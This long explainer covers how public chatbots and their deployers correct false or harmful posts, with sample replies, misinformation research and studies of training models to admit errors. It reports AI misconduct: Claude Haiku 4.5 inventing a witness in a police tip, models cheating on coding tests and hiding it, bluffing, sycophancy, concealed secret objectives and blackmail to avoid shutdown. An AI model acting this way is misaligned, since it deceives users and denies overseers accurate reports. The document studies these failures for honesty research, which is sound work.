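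1. **The output.** "My post yesterday about Priya Nair" identifies it, and "any confusion" doesn't. Someone who sees only the reply needs to know which claim to stop believing.
2. **What was wrong with it, and the evidence.** A link lets readers check for themselves, which is useful when the bot has just shown that they can't take its word.
3. **Who it harmed.** This keeps the reply from treating a false accusation as a technical matter between the bot and whoever complained.
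4. **The correct information**, if the bot has it.
5. **What the bot doesn't know**, following the same separation of record, inference and ignorance that an honest explanation needs.
6. **Who can do more**, such as delete the post, investigate the cause or pay compensation.
7. **No promise that the bot can't keep**, which rules out most promises about its future posts.

Naming the person harmed can make things worse. A woman whose picture a bot has altered may not want a second post with her name in it, so the bot should refer to "the person in this photograph" unless she asks otherwise. But if the bot accused someone by name, a correction that leaves the name out won't help people who find the accusation by searching for that name.

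The reply also has to mention the false claim without reinforcing it. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with the fact, warning readers that a false claim is coming, mentioning it once, explaining why it is wrong and repeating the fact at the end. A post on X may not have room for all of this, but it can at least begin with the fact rather than with the apologiser, as many apologies do.

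The word "sorry" is optional. It does little harm if it comes after the correction and the model doesn't elaborate on its feelings. A short post should open with the correction.

### Replies to three invented complaints

**The bot has defamed someone.** It posted that a school had suspended its head teacher, Priya Nair, for stealing. The next day, a parent links to a statement from the local council, which the bot opens. According to the council, Nair is still in her post and isn't under investigation. A bad reply would be:

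> I'm truly devastated by this. You're right to hold me to account, and I take full responsibility. I've learned from my mistake and I promise it will never happen again.

This sounds like a full apology, but a reader couldn't tell from it whom the bot had accused, or even that the accusation was false. A better reply would be:

> Priya Nair is still head teacher and is not under investigation, according to the council's statement, linked below. Yesterday I posted that her school had suspended her for stealing. That was false, and I gave no source for it. It could seriously damage her reputation, so please don't share it. I don't know where I got the claim. I can't delete the post, but I have reported it to the company that runs this account, which can.

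The bot should include the last clause only if it has reported the post. If people in the thread are now blaming the school's bookkeeper, the bot should not comment on that, because in clearing Nair it could easily accuse someone else on equally poor evidence.

**The accusation is false.** A user posts a screenshot in which the bot seems to recommend mixing bleach and vinegar. The original post is in the same thread, and the screenshot has cut off its first word. A bad reply would be:

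> You raise a really important concern, and I apologise for any confusion my post may have caused. Safety always comes first!

Most readers would take this as an admission. The bot should contradict the user plainly:

> I didn't recommend this. I wrote "Never mix bleach and vinegar" in my post above, and the screenshot leaves out "Never". Mixing them releases chlorine gas. Anyone who has already done it needs to get into fresh air and call a poison centre.

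The final sentence is for anyone who believed the screenshot. The bot doesn't accuse the user of cropping it on purpose, because it has no evidence of that and the user may have copied it from someone else already cropped.

**The bot can't verify a screenshot.** The picture appears to show the bot calling a shopkeeper an arsonist. This instance can't see the account's earlier posts. It could go wrong by writing "I would never say that, this image is fake", or by writing "I apologise for my post". Both are guesses about what happened. A better reply would be:

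> I can't see my earlier posts, so I don't know whether I wrote this. I know of no evidence that this man started the fire, and I ask that people not repeat the accusation, whoever made it. The company that runs this account can check its records. If someone sends me a link to the original post, I can read it.

The most urgent step is to discourage people from spreading the accusation, and the bot can do that without establishing who wrote it. The rule for provisional withdrawal leads to the same conclusion, because a false accusation of arson does far more harm than briefly suspending a true one.

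### What readers remember after a correction

Even an excellent reply may not undo what the false post did, partly because people go on using information after learning it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In the classic experiment, from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later correction explained that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke. They did this less if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

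A correction therefore works better if it gives readers something to replace the false claim. This is easy with a photograph, because the bot can give the right place and date, as it should have done in the Gaza cases. It is harder with Priya Nair, because "She didn't steal anything" leaves readers wondering why the bot accused her, and some will assume the accusation was partly true. If a log shows that the bot confused her with another person, saying so would answer that question. But the need for an explanation could also lead the bot to make one up. If it doesn't know the cause, it has to leave the error unexplained, even though this makes the correction somewhat weaker.

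Reputations are especially hard to restore. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) gave people false information about a political candidate and corrected it immediately. They accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the false information. Nair could get a prompt, clear correction that everyone believes and still be worse off than before. Deployers should consider this when deciding how sure a bot must be before it accuses anyone.

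*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with more than 6,500 participants. On average, corrections removed most, but not all, of the effect of misinformation. They worked less well after a delay or if people had encountered the false claim several times, and better if they came from the source of the misinformation.

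That last finding is a good argument for having the bot correct its own post rather than leaving the correction to other users or a company press release. But the original sources in these studies weren't chatbots, and people may give less weight to a retraction from a bot they think will retract anything.

### Correcting where people saw the harm

A reply mostly reaches the people still arguing in the thread. Suppose 50,000 people saw the accusation against Nair and the bot's correction got 44 views, the median for Grok's replies in the sample Bobek and colleagues collected. Then fewer than one in a thousand of the people who saw the accusation could have seen the correction.

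The deployer can do much better by attaching the correction to the false post, so that everyone who later opens it sees both. It can also notify people who liked, replied to or shared the post, as X already does when a post gets a Community Note.

A field experiment suggests some caution about also having the bot reply to everyone who repeated its claim. For *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied publicly to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, with a link to a fact-check. Over the next day, these users shared content from less reliable and more partisan sources, and their language became more toxic. Being corrected in front of others may have annoyed or embarrassed them.

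People might respond better to a bot that wrote "I gave you a wrong answer", because it would be blaming itself, but the experiment didn't test this. Notifying people who repeated the claim privately seems safer than correcting them in public. If a copy is spreading widely, though, its readers need a public correction, even if the person who posted it resents that.

Deployers also have to decide, based on the material, whether to delete the original post or leave it up with a correction. Deletion stops new readers from finding it, but people who have already seen it learn nothing, and critics may reasonably suspect a cover-up. Leaving it up with a correction is more transparent but keeps the harmful material in circulation.

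| Harmful output | What to do with the original | What readers should find there |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place or date for a photograph | Keep it, clearly marked as wrong | The right place and date, with the source |
| False accusation against a named person | Remove the accusation | A notice that it was false, naming the person unless they object |
| Sexualised picture of a real person | Remove it at once and report it where the law requires | A notice that doesn't identify the person |
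| Dangerous instructions | Remove the instructions | A warning and the safe advice |

The bot was right to post a screenshot of its own mistaken Community Note, because seeing the wrong date of a video again harms nobody. Posting a screenshot of the accusation against Nair would publish the accusation a second time.

The deployer should keep a private copy of the harmful material whenever the law allows, since investigators and the injured person's lawyers may need it. An apology means little while the material stays online unmarked, as MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh did after the agent announced a truce.

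### Making the correction hold

A bot can do most of this only through its deployer, so it needs a way to report its own errors. A useful report would link to the post and give the false claim, the evidence against it, the person at risk and how far the post has spread. Somebody also has to read the reports, and the deployer could sort them by likely harm so that a false accusation of theft doesn't wait behind fifty reports of misspelled place names.

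The deployer then has to stop other instances from repeating the claim. A crude way is to block the subject. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) links one of them, Brian Hood, to an earlier complaint. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribery.

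The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but also from correcting it. Anyone who had read the false story and asked about Hood got a broken reply, as did anyone asking about another man of the same name. A better fix would be to give each instance a short note of the false claim and the evidence against it whenever the subject comes up. Software can also check each draft against a list of withdrawn claims before the bot posts it.

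Deployers should test whether this works by asking many fresh instances the question in different words, with and without the picture if there was one. If none of 300 test replies repeats the claim, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a bot with a 1% rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That may be good enough for a photograph, but not for a serious accusation that thousands of people are asking about, since a rate just under 1% could still produce almost ten new false posts per thousand questions.

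### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11.30 pm on 18 July 2026, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information. For more than two months nobody knew about this harmful output, so nobody could challenge it.

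Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". But the page contained no description of the killer. Claude also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank.

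Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false lead in a murder inquiry is arguably destructive, but the model evidently didn't treat it that way.

Askell and colleagues warn in the constitution that a model may find it hard to tell a training environment from real use, and should therefore be careful about causing real harm. Claude may have thought the form was part of an exercise. It's impossible to tell from the tip whether it did, and a Claude model asked about it now could only guess.

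Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its own report two days later. The police then searched their records and found the tip, which the system had marked as spam and never passed on to investigators.

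The Philadelphia police department was not reassured. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families", it said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and it called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports that the department also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

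The company's acknowledgement does quite well on several points. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the tip along with other incidents, quotes the model's words, points out that the website gave no description, and admits the gap in the company's instructions. That admission partly answers the worry that a company will blame its model's decisions, though people at Anthropic had also chosen to run the test on live websites. The company notified every government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. That step is a sacrifice and is more convincing than a promise to do better.

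Anthropic's report is weaker in its list of incidents, which describes this kind as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The form was sensitive, but the main problem was that Claude had made up a witness. Sinkewicz (2026) rightly puts the invention in the headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*.

Anthropic also described the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". This seems true of the tip, but largely because a spam filter blocked it. If it had got through, detectives could have spent time on it or told a family that someone had come forward. People who acknowledge a near miss should say what prevented the harm, because otherwise "minimal impact" sounds like a result of their own precautions.

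The remedy may not fully fit this case either. Fortune quotes Anthropic's view that most of the incidents show "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and reports that the company is changing its training to make misbehaviour less likely. Claude didn't have to work around any restriction to send the tip. Training a model to stop at obstacles wouldn't necessarily teach it not to invent evidence when nothing is blocking it.

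If these dates are right, 81 days passed between the tip and the notification, and for 72 of them Anthropic didn't know the tip existed. The model couldn't have reported an error it hadn't recognised. Most of the delay therefore came from a failure of monitoring, and an automatic alert whenever a test model submitted a form to an outside website could have reduced those 72 days to minutes.

The other nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic was looking into several kinds of incident and may have wanted to understand them before contacting anyone. But the police needed only the date, the page and the fact that the witness didn't exist. Anthropic could have sent them those details the day it found the tip and the full explanation later.

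## Training models to admit mistakes

In autumn 2026, researchers gave language models programming tasks that none of them could complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the specification. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that three of the models cheated in a total of 264 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those (27%). In one attempt, a model dropped a rule that the specification required, then reported that "all five tests pass". This was true, but the model didn't tell the user that it had dropped the rule.

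Models learn habits like this partly from how developers reward them, so a developer who wants a bot to admit its mistakes in public has to start with the rewards.

### How rewards discourage admissions

A lot of reinforcement learning now uses tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. Suppose the program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while writing "I don't know" scores nothing. The developer can fix this by deducting *λ* points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ* on average, so "I don't know" scores higher when *λ* is larger than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is about 0.43 when *p* is 30%.

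The problem is harder when software can check one kind of answer but not the other. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked two small models whether short Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which software can confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which testing can never fully prove. Because "correct" was rewarded without being checked, a model could bluff by giving that answer for a buggy program and always be rewarded.

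A model gets a reward of *b* for bluffing and *r* for a working example, which it has probability *p* of finding. Honesty has the higher average reward when *pr* is greater than *b*. Even when bluffing had only a slight advantage, with *pr* at 95% of *b*, both models ended up calling at least 97% of the buggy programs correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran a similar experiment with logic puzzles and examined the hidden states of the models that had learned to bluff. A probe could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, although the models now gave the same answer to both. Training had taught the models to stop reporting a difference that they still represented internally.

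Training on human ratings can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this effect. If raters favour answers that accept whatever the question assumes, the second model can learn to give agreement higher scores. Further training then makes the chatbot more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among its high-scoring ones.

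This pressure doesn't always discourage admissions. A chatbot that has learned to please will defend its post to a fan and apologise for it to a critic, so frequent apologies in the logs don't show a developer that the chatbot is honest.

### Paying for the confession separately

OpenAI's approach is to ask the model for an admission separately from its answer. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues described this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the method, it works like this:

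1. The model answers the request as usual, and training rewards the answer for how well it does the task.
2. The model then writes a confession, a separate report on what it has just done.
3. Training rewards the confession for honesty. This reward is separate from the one for the task.

Suppose a model earns ten points by cheating on a coding task, and an honest confession earns two. If confessing meant losing the ten points, the model would score higher by hiding the cheating. With separate rewards for the task and the confession, it keeps the ten points and gains two more, so it has no reason to hide anything.

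The drawback is that the model still earns ten points for cheating, so the method exposes misbehaviour but does not by itself discourage it. If the developer started deducting points for what the model confessed, the model would again have an incentive to hide its cheating.

OpenAI's trained models had a low false negative rate, meaning they rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that confessed to everything would have a false negative rate of zero, so the rate of false confessions matters just as much for a public bot.

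The method also depends on the model knowing what it did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that models can sincerely misdescribe their own actions, and that confession training covers only one kind of report. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented sighting, an immediate confession might have alerted Anthropic that night, but only if the model had recognised that inventing a witness was wrong and somebody had been reading the confessions.

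*Split Personality Training* warns that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its ordinary work, because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work. It proposes instead putting an honest reviewer in a small set of extra weights. Software switches these weights off while the main model is answering.

### Practising on false answers

A cheaper method teaches the model to admit simple factual errors, in the hope that it will then admit other things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations. It learned to write the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so it practised admitting its own mistakes.

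The test was very different from the training. The researchers gave the model long tasks and used its system prompt to assign a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside email address. They also told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they questioned it and scored its answers from 0 to 1, counting both missed objectives and false admissions. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. The fine-tuned version scored 0.98, and when it had no secret objective, it wrongly admitted to one at most 1% of the time.

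The habit of admitting errors did spread, but the model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before. It also answered less candidly when the questions were about harm. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". This is a problem for public challenges, because people who confront a bot are usually accusing it of harm.

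In one of two further experiments that help explain when the habit spreads, the researchers trained the model on the admissions alone, with the wrong answers already filled in. When they then asked about its secret objectives, it revealed no details on any task. A developer should therefore use the model's own mistakes rather than a stock collection of other people's.

The other experiment used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, so it presumably believed its wrong answers. Training it to disown those answers mostly failed to make it more candid elsewhere, while training it to stand by them worked much better. The model apparently learned a general habit of reporting what it believed. A developer who trains a bot to retract claims it still believes may only be teaching it to say what the trainer wants. Training examples for public challenges should therefore present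 the evidence first, so that the model has a reason to change its mind before it retracts.

As a side effect, fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. That probably helped the model reveal objectives that its prompt told it to hide, but it could also make it easier for a crowd to pressure a public bot into ignoring its operator's instructions.

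Admitting to a secret objective written in the system prompt is also easier than noticing that a photograph is not from Yemen. And models' descriptions of themselves don't always match what they do. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that this mismatch can occur in models that have learned bad behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning.

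### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* assigns the reporting to a role separate from the assistant. The researchers added this role, called the observer, to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The observer shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about it in the third person. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy, which the researchers judged by comparing its answers with what the assistant did.

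In one example, the assistant falsely claims to have run code. When the user asks about this, it maintains the claim, but the observer correctly reports that no code ran.

The researchers compared several ways of detecting sycophancy, lies, cheating and similar behaviour, and scored each on how well it separated bad cases from innocent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
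|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A stronger model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. Training the observer also made the assistant more candid, or at least easier to read, as asking it directly now scored 0.892.

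A deployer could send a complaint to an observer before the assistant replies. This would help most when the assistant had information showing that its statement was false, and much less with honest mistakes, since the observer has no more facts about the world than the assistant. The researchers tested only one model, and only on yes-or-no questions, so the accuracy of the observer's explanations is unknown. They also advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, because it could learn to evade the observer.

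### Twenty runs of the same training

All these methods train a model to admit its mistakes, but the habit may not last through the further training that developers usually do. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to failure disclosure when later training neither rewards nor forbids it.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 135 of which showed a failed search ending in an honest report. Then they ran reinforcement learning for 300 steps, rewarding the model only for solving the puzzle. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only the random choices, such as the order of the puzzles.

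The 20 models were about equally good at Countdown, solving between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test puzzles. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. When the models didn't admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as right.

The training did not consistently reduce disclosure. The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures, and ten of the 20 runs ended above that figure and ten below. The reward favored neither admitting failures nor hiding them, so small chance differences between runs decided the result.

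Even very small accidents of training could change the final disclosure rate. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the random choices fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of calculations. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the change altered the rounding errors. Final disclosure rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another test, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices. The final rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, though this was the most extreme of eight such tests and the typical spread was much smaller.

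Disclosure also varied widely in a second model family and on a task that required finding the shortest path through a grid. It varied in larger Qwen models too, though their solve rates were less stable. A few small experiments with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread.

### Where an admission breaks down

To admit a failure, a model must check its answer, reach a point where it could report the result, begin the report and finish it. Feng and colleagues investigated which of these steps went wrong.

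In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but they differed in what they did next. The honest reports in the fine-tuning examples had started on a new paragraph, so the researchers inserted a paragraph break at that point and let the model continue. In the main set of models, this raised admissions from 71% to 83% and reduced the differences between runs by more than half. Letting the model continue from the same point without the break raised admissions only to 76%.

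Adding a message stating that the attempt was wrong had no consistent further effect, but giving the model the first two words of an admission raised the rate by another 14 percentage points on average.

Given that result, developers should be cautious about assuming that a silent bot needs more evidence, because it may have enough and still not start an admission. But the experiments used small models that had learned one format, and the weak step differed on other tasks. In a grid puzzle, for instance, models rarely checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to their training. The experiments also can't show whether a silent model had noticed its failure.

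To test whether admitting failure is unstable because of something special about failure, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," which they added to a random half of the fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning, some models never used the phrase and others used it in 90% of their answers. The researchers then ended each puzzle with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and included the phrase in the examples only after A. At the end of training, 19 of 20 models followed this rule perfectly.

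So the behaviour is unstable because it is loosely specified. The instruction "Admit mistakes where appropriate" is closer to the random phrase than to the marker. A developer would probably get steadier behaviour from a rule tied to something the model can detect, such as "If a linked record contradicts your post, begin your reply by withdrawing the claim."

### A penalty for drifting away

The obvious remedy is to reward disclosure directly, and Feng and colleagues accept that this can work. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. In their coding experiments, once a model had stopped reporting failures altogether, there were no reports for the reward to reinforce.

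They therefore tried to keep the model close to its starting point. They added a penalty to every token (a word or part of a word) in answers that were wrong but properly laid out:

Penalty = *β* ÷ (32 × 1,024) × the sum of (*e*ʳ − *r* − 1) over those tokens

*r* = ln(starting model's probability for the token ÷ current model's probability for it)

The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.04 in training. The division scales the penalty by a fixed amount. If the two models give a token the same probability, *r* and the penalty are both 0. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write the token as the model being trained, the part in brackets is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If it was one-tenth as likely, the part in brackets is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model is free to change how it reaches them.

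| Setting | Spread in disclosure, compared with no penalty | Average disclosure | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 47% | 63% → 68% | −6 points |
| Shortest path, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% | No clear change | −8 points |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters | 32% | 32% → 80% | +7 points |

The penalty made the runs much more alike in all three settings, but it also made the small models solve fewer puzzles. Part of the benefit in Countdown came from slower learning. When Feng and colleagues compared models with about the same solve rate, the penalty reduced the spread by 36% rather than 53%.

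Protecting only the part of the answer that contains the report had no detectable effect, so it was not a way to avoid the drawback of protecting the whole answer. Protecting the failed reasoning that comes before the report worked about as well as protecting the whole answer, but the drawback was about as large. The larger model did better in both respects, though this result comes from one model on one task.

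A penalty like this preserves whatever the starting model does, even if that model answers complaints with "I do not spread fake news". The developer therefore first has to produce a model that admits its mistakes accurately.

### Training with reasons and stories

Anthropic has evidence that models learn more from examples of good behaviour when the examples include the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the model also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

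A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice, worked just as well even though it looked nothing like the test. The most important step in preparing these examples was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed good "mental health", including managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers aren't sure that the psychological content was responsible, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might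 have had the same effect.

Stories about an AI that takes criticism calmly are close to the training material a public bot needs. But the reported results cover blackmail, sabotage, framing people for crimes, knowledge of the constitution and a broad automated assessment. None isolates how Claude replies when someone accuses it of an error. A model trained on such stories could learn to stay calm without learning to correct its mistakes.

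It is also unclear how well training on reasons survives later rewards for bad behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared a model trained on assigned rules with one whose rules were grounded in values, after both were rewarded for cheating at coding. On one set of impossible tasks, the model with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the model with value-grounded rules 13%. On another test, both cheated 37% of the time. After ordinary coding training, the model with value-grounded rules cheated more on the impossible tasks, at 6.4% against 0.5%.

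### Building a balanced test

None of this work tested a model in a public argument about its own post. A developer could build such a test, and a matching training set, as follows:

1. **Collect the bot's own posts** and have people check them against reliable records. Keep 500 that were false and 500 that were true.
2. **Write an accusation against each post.** Accusations against the false posts are true, and accusations against the true posts are false.
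3. **Write each accusation politely and with hostility**, without changing its content.
4. **Write each of those with and without a link.** For a true accusation, the link leads to a record that contradicts the post. For a false one, it leads to something that only looks relevant, such as a court record about another man with the same name.

This gives 4,000 cases. Li and colleagues' training set also used equal numbers, as did *Contextual Drag* (2026), which trained a model to check draft answers using 40,000 correct drafts and 40,000 incorrect ones. True and false accusations also have to be balanced within each tone, because if most of the hostile accusations were true, the bot would learn to treat anger as evidence that it had made a mistake.

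For a similar reason, some of the links must be misleading. Otherwise the bot could do well by retracting whenever it saw a link, without opening it. The developer should also add cases in which the bot can't see the post or any record of it, and the right answer is that it doesn't know.

The main score would be the correction rate from *Challenging the Evaluator*, which here means the share of false posts the bot retracts minus the share of true posts it retracts. A second score would compare the bot's decisions on polite and hostile versions of each accusation, since the decision should not depend on tone. People would then check whether the bot identifies the claim, gives the right information and avoids inventing a cause for the mistake. Expressions of regret would not affect the scoring.

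To see why, suppose three bots each face 100 accusations, half of them true, and apologise whenever they retract. The numbers are invented.

| Bot | Retracts when the accusation is true | Retracts when it is false | Points for apologising | Points for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Never gives way | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks the evidence | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 | 90 |

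If the developer rewards apologies, the bot that always gives way scores twice as much as the one that checks, so reinforcement learning would train the second bot to stop checking. Using only true accusations wouldn't help, because the bot that always gives way would still win by 50 points to 45. The bot that checks scores higher only in the last column.

Even rewarding only accurate admissions may lead a model to make false ones if the reward is too large. In the experiment with Python programs, Bottman and Oblomkov never rewarded a model for calling a correct program buggy. When the average reward for reporting a real bug was twice the reward for "correct", the two models still recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs as correct, about as many as before. When it was three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Each model was run only once at each reward level, and the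 models were judging other people's code, but a developer should still watch for false retractions throughout training.

### From the test to the public

A good score on a balanced test doesn't guarantee that challenges will improve what the bot tells people. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *a* be the share of challenged answers that were right to begin with, *c* the share of wrong answers that the bot corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Then:

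Change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging a model improves its accuracy only if *a*, the share of its answers that were right to begin with, is below the break-even point, *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). One small model, OLMo-2 7B, started with 76.6% of its answers right and had a break-even point of 74.2%, so it probably lost a little accuracy when challenged. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% and had a break-even point of 93.2%, so it gained accuracy.

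The careful bot in the invented example corrects 90% of its false posts when challenged but also retracts 10% of its true ones, so challenges improve its accuracy only if fewer than 90% of the challenged posts are true. If a political campaign objects to everything the bot posts, and 95% of those posts are true, the challenges will lower its accuracy by five percentage points. To break even, the bot could retract no more than about 4.7% of its true posts. A developer should therefore estimate how often real complaints are justified and use that estimate to set the acceptable rate of retracting true posts.

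The test should also differ from the training set in more than its wording. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. For example, a developer might train on disputes about photographs and quotations and test on accusations against named people.

Finally, one trained model isn't enough to judge a training method. Someone who ran Feng and colleagues' procedure once might have got the model that admitted 90% of its failures or the one that admitted 26%, and couldn't have told which from the solve rate. Few companies can afford to retrain a large model 20 times. But they could save it partway through the last stage of training, continue from there several times, and test each version before choosing one to release.
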